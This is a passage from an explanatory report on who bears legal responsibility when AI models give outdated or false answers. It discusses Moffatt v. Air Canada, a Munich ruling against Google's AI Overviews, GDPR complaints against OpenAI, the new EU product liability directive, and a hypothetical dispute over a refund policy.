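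| Organisation running the assistant | Its own policy changes, the documents behind each answer | The model's training | Old files in the corpus, missing end dates, the system prompt |
| Publisher of the old page | That its own rule or fact has changed | Which systems still use the page | The page itself, with a notice, a link or a redirect |
| User | What the answer is for, sometimes news of the change | Whether the system searched, how old its copy was | Their own reliance on the answer, by checking it |

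One company often has several of these roles. When GPT-5.6 Luna named Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive, OpenAI was both the developer and the search provider, and PayPal had published the old article that Luna cited. PayPal knew that Chriss had left, but it could not see that an assistant was relying on the article. OpenAI could have seen from its records that Luna had not opened any page, but not that the answer was wrong.

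Publishers also have limited control over outdated answers. They can correct a page today, but search services may keep using a stored copy for a day or more, other sites may keep their own copies for years, and a model that has finished training will not change.

A common principle in the economics of law is to place a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. When a model fails to search when it should have, the responsible party is usually the developer, who can change the search decision for all users at once. When an answer relies on a document that a company has withdrawn, the responsible party is the company, which knows about the change before anyone else. Responsibility is harder to assign for old pages on the open web, because their publishers gain little by maintaining them and a search provider would have to detect each change from other pages.

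### Expected behaviour or product defect

Wired called the wrong answers about Nicolás Maduro's capture expected behaviour and reminded readers that AI platforms are likely to be "stuck in the past". The Tow Center objected, in its CJR article, that this leaves users to anticipate errors caused by signals they can't see or control. It argued that if a company advertises real-time search as the feature that keeps its answers current, failing to search on a straightforward question about current events is a product defect.

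The strength of that argument depends on what each company promised. The Tow Center quotes Perplexity as promising that "content is sourced from the Web in real time". An answer describing Venezuela "as of late 2025", hours after the raid, plainly fell short of that. OpenAI's marketing made the weaker promise that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask". That allows for ChatGPT wrongly choosing not to search, although a customer could fairly expect it to search when asked about that day's news.

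EU consumer law takes a similar approach. Under the 2019 directive on digital content and services, a service must have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, which depend partly on the seller's advertising. A paying user whose assistant regularly failed to search could ask the company to fix the problem and, if it didn't, claim a price reduction or end the contract. National law, not the directive, governs compensation for decisions based on wrong answers.

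In Wired's favour, no method of deciding when to search is right every time. The models Kale tested sometimes skipped a search they needed, and searching every time has drawbacks too, so an assistant is likely to miss some recent events. A warning also protects readers today, whoever is to blame.

A failure that happens often enough to be expected can still be a defect if the seller should have prevented it. The Tow Center has the better argument about responsibility, because only the companies can change when their systems search.

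There is still a good case for leaving some checking to users, who know what is at stake and can often check with little effort. In the tests by Walters and colleagues, one click on the cited source would usually have exposed an outdated answer. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* encourages users to verify important information and lists the knowledge cutoff among the model's limitations.

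However, people check an answer only if they have a reason to doubt it. Barrett had one because he already knew about the raid when he asked, but someone who only wanted the name of Venezuela's president would not. Checking by users works best for high-stakes decisions, and only if the company provides a date and a working link with the answer.

### A chatbot that contradicted its company's website

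Few courts have decided who pays for a wrong answer from an AI system. The rulings discussed here show which defences succeed, though none concerned an answer known to be outdated.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week of the first booking, but did not get the reduction. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

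The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats this as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that a loss resulted. The tribunal found all five and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had raised three defences:

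- **The chatbot was responsible for its own statements.** That was how the tribunal understood the company's argument, which it called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website.
- **The correct rule was one click away.** The tribunal saw no reason why customers should double-check one part of a website against another, or know which part was accurate.
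- **The company's terms excluded the claim.** Air Canada never submitted the relevant terms. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether such a clause could have worked.

The decision does not explain why the chatbot was wrong. It may have repeated an earlier policy, or someone may have worded the reply badly. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that month, so Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model. The company did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the finding of carelessness seems to rest mainly on the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page.

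On that reasoning, a company would have trouble defending any outdated answer that its own website contradicts. But the tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia. Its ruling is not a court decision, as Business Law Today notes, so other judges are free to ignore it.

A German court has since reached a similar result for a search engine. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Some summaries had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did. The court called the summaries Google's own statements and rejected the defence that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources themselves.

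Google will challenge the judgment and insists that the case concerns isolated errors, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026). An outdated answer would also be harder to contest on these grounds, because the cited page often supports it. The Munich claimants were the subjects of the false statements, so a reader who loses money by acting on a summary would have to rely on different rules.

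### Personal data that is no longer correct

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) expressly requires up-to-date information, but only about people, so it doesn't cover an answer that describes a repealed tax as still in force. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be accurate and, "where necessary, kept up to date". Whoever processes the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose it is used for. An answer that gives someone's former employer as the current one could break this rule.

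The privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI that test the rule. The first, from 2024, involves a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the data and told the complainant that correction was not possible. The second, from 2025, concerns ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man named Holmen had murdered two of his children.

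Neither statement was ever true, so these are complaints about false information. But they raise the question of whether the duty covers only a model's answers or also its parameters, which matters just as much for outdated facts. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that OpenAI has updated its model so it no longer repeats the claim about Holmen. The group noyb thinks the false information may still be in the training data and wants the regulator to order OpenAI to fine-tune the model.

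If the requirement covers only a model's answers, a developer can comply by having the model search for current information about a person. But if it also covers the parameters, the developer has to remove old facts from them, which is much harder, as the failed edits in Liu and colleagues' tests showed.

OpenAI displays a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. noyb argues that the notice does not release the company from its duty, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*.

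The Irish regulator now handles both cases. The first was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, and the second is pending a year later. Italy's regulator had moved faster, fining OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations. But Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that the Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026. For now, a person with an outdated entry can cite a clear rule, but there is little sign of how regulators will apply it.

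### Wrong advice in a newspaper

When a wrong answer injures someone, product liability may apply. The injured person would then have to prove that a product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's highest court has considered whether bad advice can make a product defective.

On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper recommended a poultice of grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. Readers were to leave it on for two to five hours, but the author had meant minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the judges ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. Their reasoning had three steps:

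1. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, judged by characteristics of the product itself.
2. The advice was a service, and the paper was only the medium that carried it. The error concerned neither the presentation nor the use of the newspaper as an object.
3. The directive then in force covered products and left services to separate rules.

The publisher, the printer and the author were therefore not liable without fault. The court left open claims on other grounds, such as negligence. The same would presumably apply to a newspaper that reprinted a medical recommendation after it had been withdrawn.

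### Software, updates and information in the new directive

The EU has since replaced those rules. European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) names software as a product and treats AI providers as manufacturers. It also keeps information outside its scope. For an outdated answer, the main provisions work as follows:

| Provision | Consequence for an outdated answer |
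|---|---|
| Software is a product, even if it runs in the cloud. | An AI assistant can be a defective product. |
| Information is not a product, and neither is the content of an e-book or media file. | The old page that the assistant found cannot be one. |
| Only injury, damage to property and loss of data count, with exceptions for professional use. | A lost refund or a bad investment does not. |
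| A better or updated version does not by itself make an older one defective. | An early knowledge cutoff is not enough. |
| A manufacturer remains liable for missing updates "necessary to maintain safety" while it controls the software. | An app that goes on giving a withdrawn drug dose might qualify. |
| Warnings do not make a defective product safe. | A notice that answers may be outdated is no complete defence. |
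| A third party's contribution does not reduce liability, but the injured person's own fault can. | The manufacturer cannot pass the blame to the old page's publisher. A careless user may get less. |

The directive's preamble defines a defect as a lack of safety and expressly excludes fitness for use as a test. The missed searches about Maduro were not defects in this legal sense, despite the Tow Center's term, because they made the assistants less useful but did not put users in physical danger.

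The provision on missing updates could help people harmed by outdated information, but it may not cover them. The preamble explains the provision in terms of security flaws in software and adds that the directive creates no obligation to provide updates. A manufacturer could argue that new medical facts are information and not a software update. An injured user could reply that the provision itself mentions safety in general. No court has decided the point.

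The line between software and information is just as uncertain. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes a test and illustrates it with two versions of the horseradish case. In one, an AI system shows a user someone else's post containing a typing error that turns eight minutes into eight hours. Because the system only displays the post, the institute would treat the post like printed advice. In the other, the system generates the recipe from several sources and itself states eight hours. The system's own function has then caused the injury, so the directive can apply.

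Responsibility for an outdated answer is often unclear. When a model accurately restates a superseded guideline, it generates the words, but the error comes from the source. An argument for liability is that the system selected that source over a current one, and people use it to select and combine sources. An argument against is that the user would have suffered the same harm by reading the guideline directly.

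The directive clearly includes information supplied by a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer controls that service. Such a service counts as a component of the product. The preamble gives the example of the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A claimant might likewise argue that a search index is a component of an assistant sold for its up-to-date answers, although the drafters do not mention this case.

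The institute also had to ask whether a chatbot is a product or a service, since the directive excludes services. Its tentative answer depends on who mainly uses the software, judged by who chose it, who decides when to run it, who enters the prompts and who first checks the output. A person who asks a chatbot for a restaurant recommendation is using a product, while a restaurant guide that runs a chatbot in the background is itself the product's user and is providing a service.

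Even if a product is defective, the injured person has to prove that the defect caused the harm. This can be difficult when an answer only prompted someone to make a decision. But the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant records, which could reveal whether the assistant searched and what it read. If proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

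The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). An assistant released earlier stays under the old rules unless its developer substantially modifies it. Countries also have to pass their own laws, because a directive does not normally give one private party a claim against another. As of 4 December, the Austrian government had not yet submitted its bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

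For purely financial losses, people in the EU still depend on contracts and national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. However, that act mainly regulates companies and gives harmed customers no general right to compensation.

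### Mushroom guides and flight charts

American courts have made a similar distinction between books and tools. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill and needed liver transplants after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild ones to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their claims against the publisher. It held that product liability covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no general duty to check whether its books are accurate.

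The same court had ruled differently on aeronautical charts. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), a chart for landing at Las Vegas showed two views that seemed to have the same scale, although one covered five times the distance of the other. An airliner crashed, and the court treated the chart as a defective product. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen had charted a faulty landing procedure that came from the government, and the court still held the company liable without fault.

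In *Winter*, the judges distinguished charts from a book about mushrooms. They compared a chart to a compass, since pilots use both as technical tools, and the book to one about how to use a compass. They also suggested that software might belong with the charts if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

*Brocklesby* is the closest of these cases to an AI system that faithfully restates an outdated source. Jeppesen did not create the error either, but it turned someone else's data into a chart and sold it as a tool for people to rely on. But a general chatbot answers questions on any subject in ordinary prose, much like an encyclopedia. An assistant built for one technical task, such as calculating drug doses, would resemble a chart more than a general chatbot does.

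These precedents don't settle how courts will treat AI. Product liability law differs between states, and the European Law Institute notes that American courts no longer rule out treating software as a product. Federal law gives online platforms broad immunity for content that others wrote. This immunity would probably protect a search engine that lists an old page, but it is weaker for an answer that the company's own model generated.

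### High-risk systems and terms of use

The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to prevent errors. The relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Under Article 15, such a system must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its lifecycle, and its provider must state that level in the instructions. Article 72 requires the provider to monitor how the system performs after release. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor it too, and to make sure that any input data the organisation controls is relevant.

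These duties would cover outdated information fairly well. A system that assessed benefit claims for an authority using last year's income limits would no longer be accurate, even if its software had not changed. But an amendment has postponed the duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay could also affect injured people, because the liability directive presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered.

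Terms of use, by contrast, tend to shift responsibility to the user. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for instance, told users not to treat output as a sole source of truth. Companies can also assign losses by contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent.

Under the new directive, a company cannot use a contract to exclude liability for an injury. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a clause like JPMorgan's may be valid for those, subject to national law on unfair terms.

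### A withdrawn refund policy

Suppose a shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30 for purchases made on or after 1 March. It publishes the new policy on its website but leaves the old one among the files that its AI assistant searches. A customer buys a coat for €400 on 1 April and two weeks later asks the assistant how long the return period is. The assistant says 60 days. The customer brings the coat back on 15 May, and the shop refuses it because the deadline was 1 May.

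| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | The shop owes the customer compensation. |
| Product Liability Directive | No claim, because the loss is purely financial. |
| GDPR | No claim, because a return policy is not personal data. |
| AI Act's accuracy and monitoring duties | Not applicable, because a shop's refund assistant is not a high-risk system. |

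The case against the shop is stronger than the one against Air Canada because we know what caused the error: the shop itself changed the rule and left the old file in place. The customer could have checked the website, but Moffatt could have too, and he still won. The shop would have to take back the coat and refund €400 to put the customer in the position they would have been in without the wrong answer, provided they would otherwise have returned the coat in time.

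If the customer had first asked on 10 May, the answer would have been just as wrong but would have done them no harm, since the deadline had already passed. For a coat bought in February, 60 days would have been correct, so deleting the old policy would cause new errors. The shop should instead record when that policy stopped applying and have the assistant ask for the date of purchase.

The shop would have little chance of recovering the money from the model's developer. If the assistant found only the old policy, the model repeated what the shop had supplied. The shop would have a better argument if the prompt had also contained the new policy, with a later date, and the model had still quoted the old one. Even then, the result would depend on the contract between the two companies, and the shop would have to compensate the customer first.

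A general notice that answers may be outdated would probably not protect the shop, given how the tribunal in British Columbia and the court in Munich responded to similar arguments. A specific notice might, because if the assistant had said its copy of the policy was from January and linked to the current one, the customer could less easily claim to have reasonably relied on the answer.

The shop can also prevent the error with the least effort. If 1,000 customers ask about returns and each spends two minutes checking the website, that adds up to about 33 hours. An employee could put an end date on the old file in a few minutes.

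The result changes if the answer causes injury or property damage. Suppose the shop sells heaters, the assistant gives a withdrawn safety instruction, and following it causes a fire in the customer's home. The loss includes property damage, so the new directive could apply. A shop that offers the assistant under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, and the developer may be liable alongside it for a defective component. Both could argue that the assistant had only displayed information, or that it was part of the shop's service.

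The customer might instead have asked a public assistant such as ChatGPT about the shop's policy. If it had found an old copy of the policy on another website and answered 60 days, the shop would owe nothing for the error because it would have made no statement to the customer. The customer would have to claim against OpenAI, which tells users to verify important information, and would probably bear the loss.
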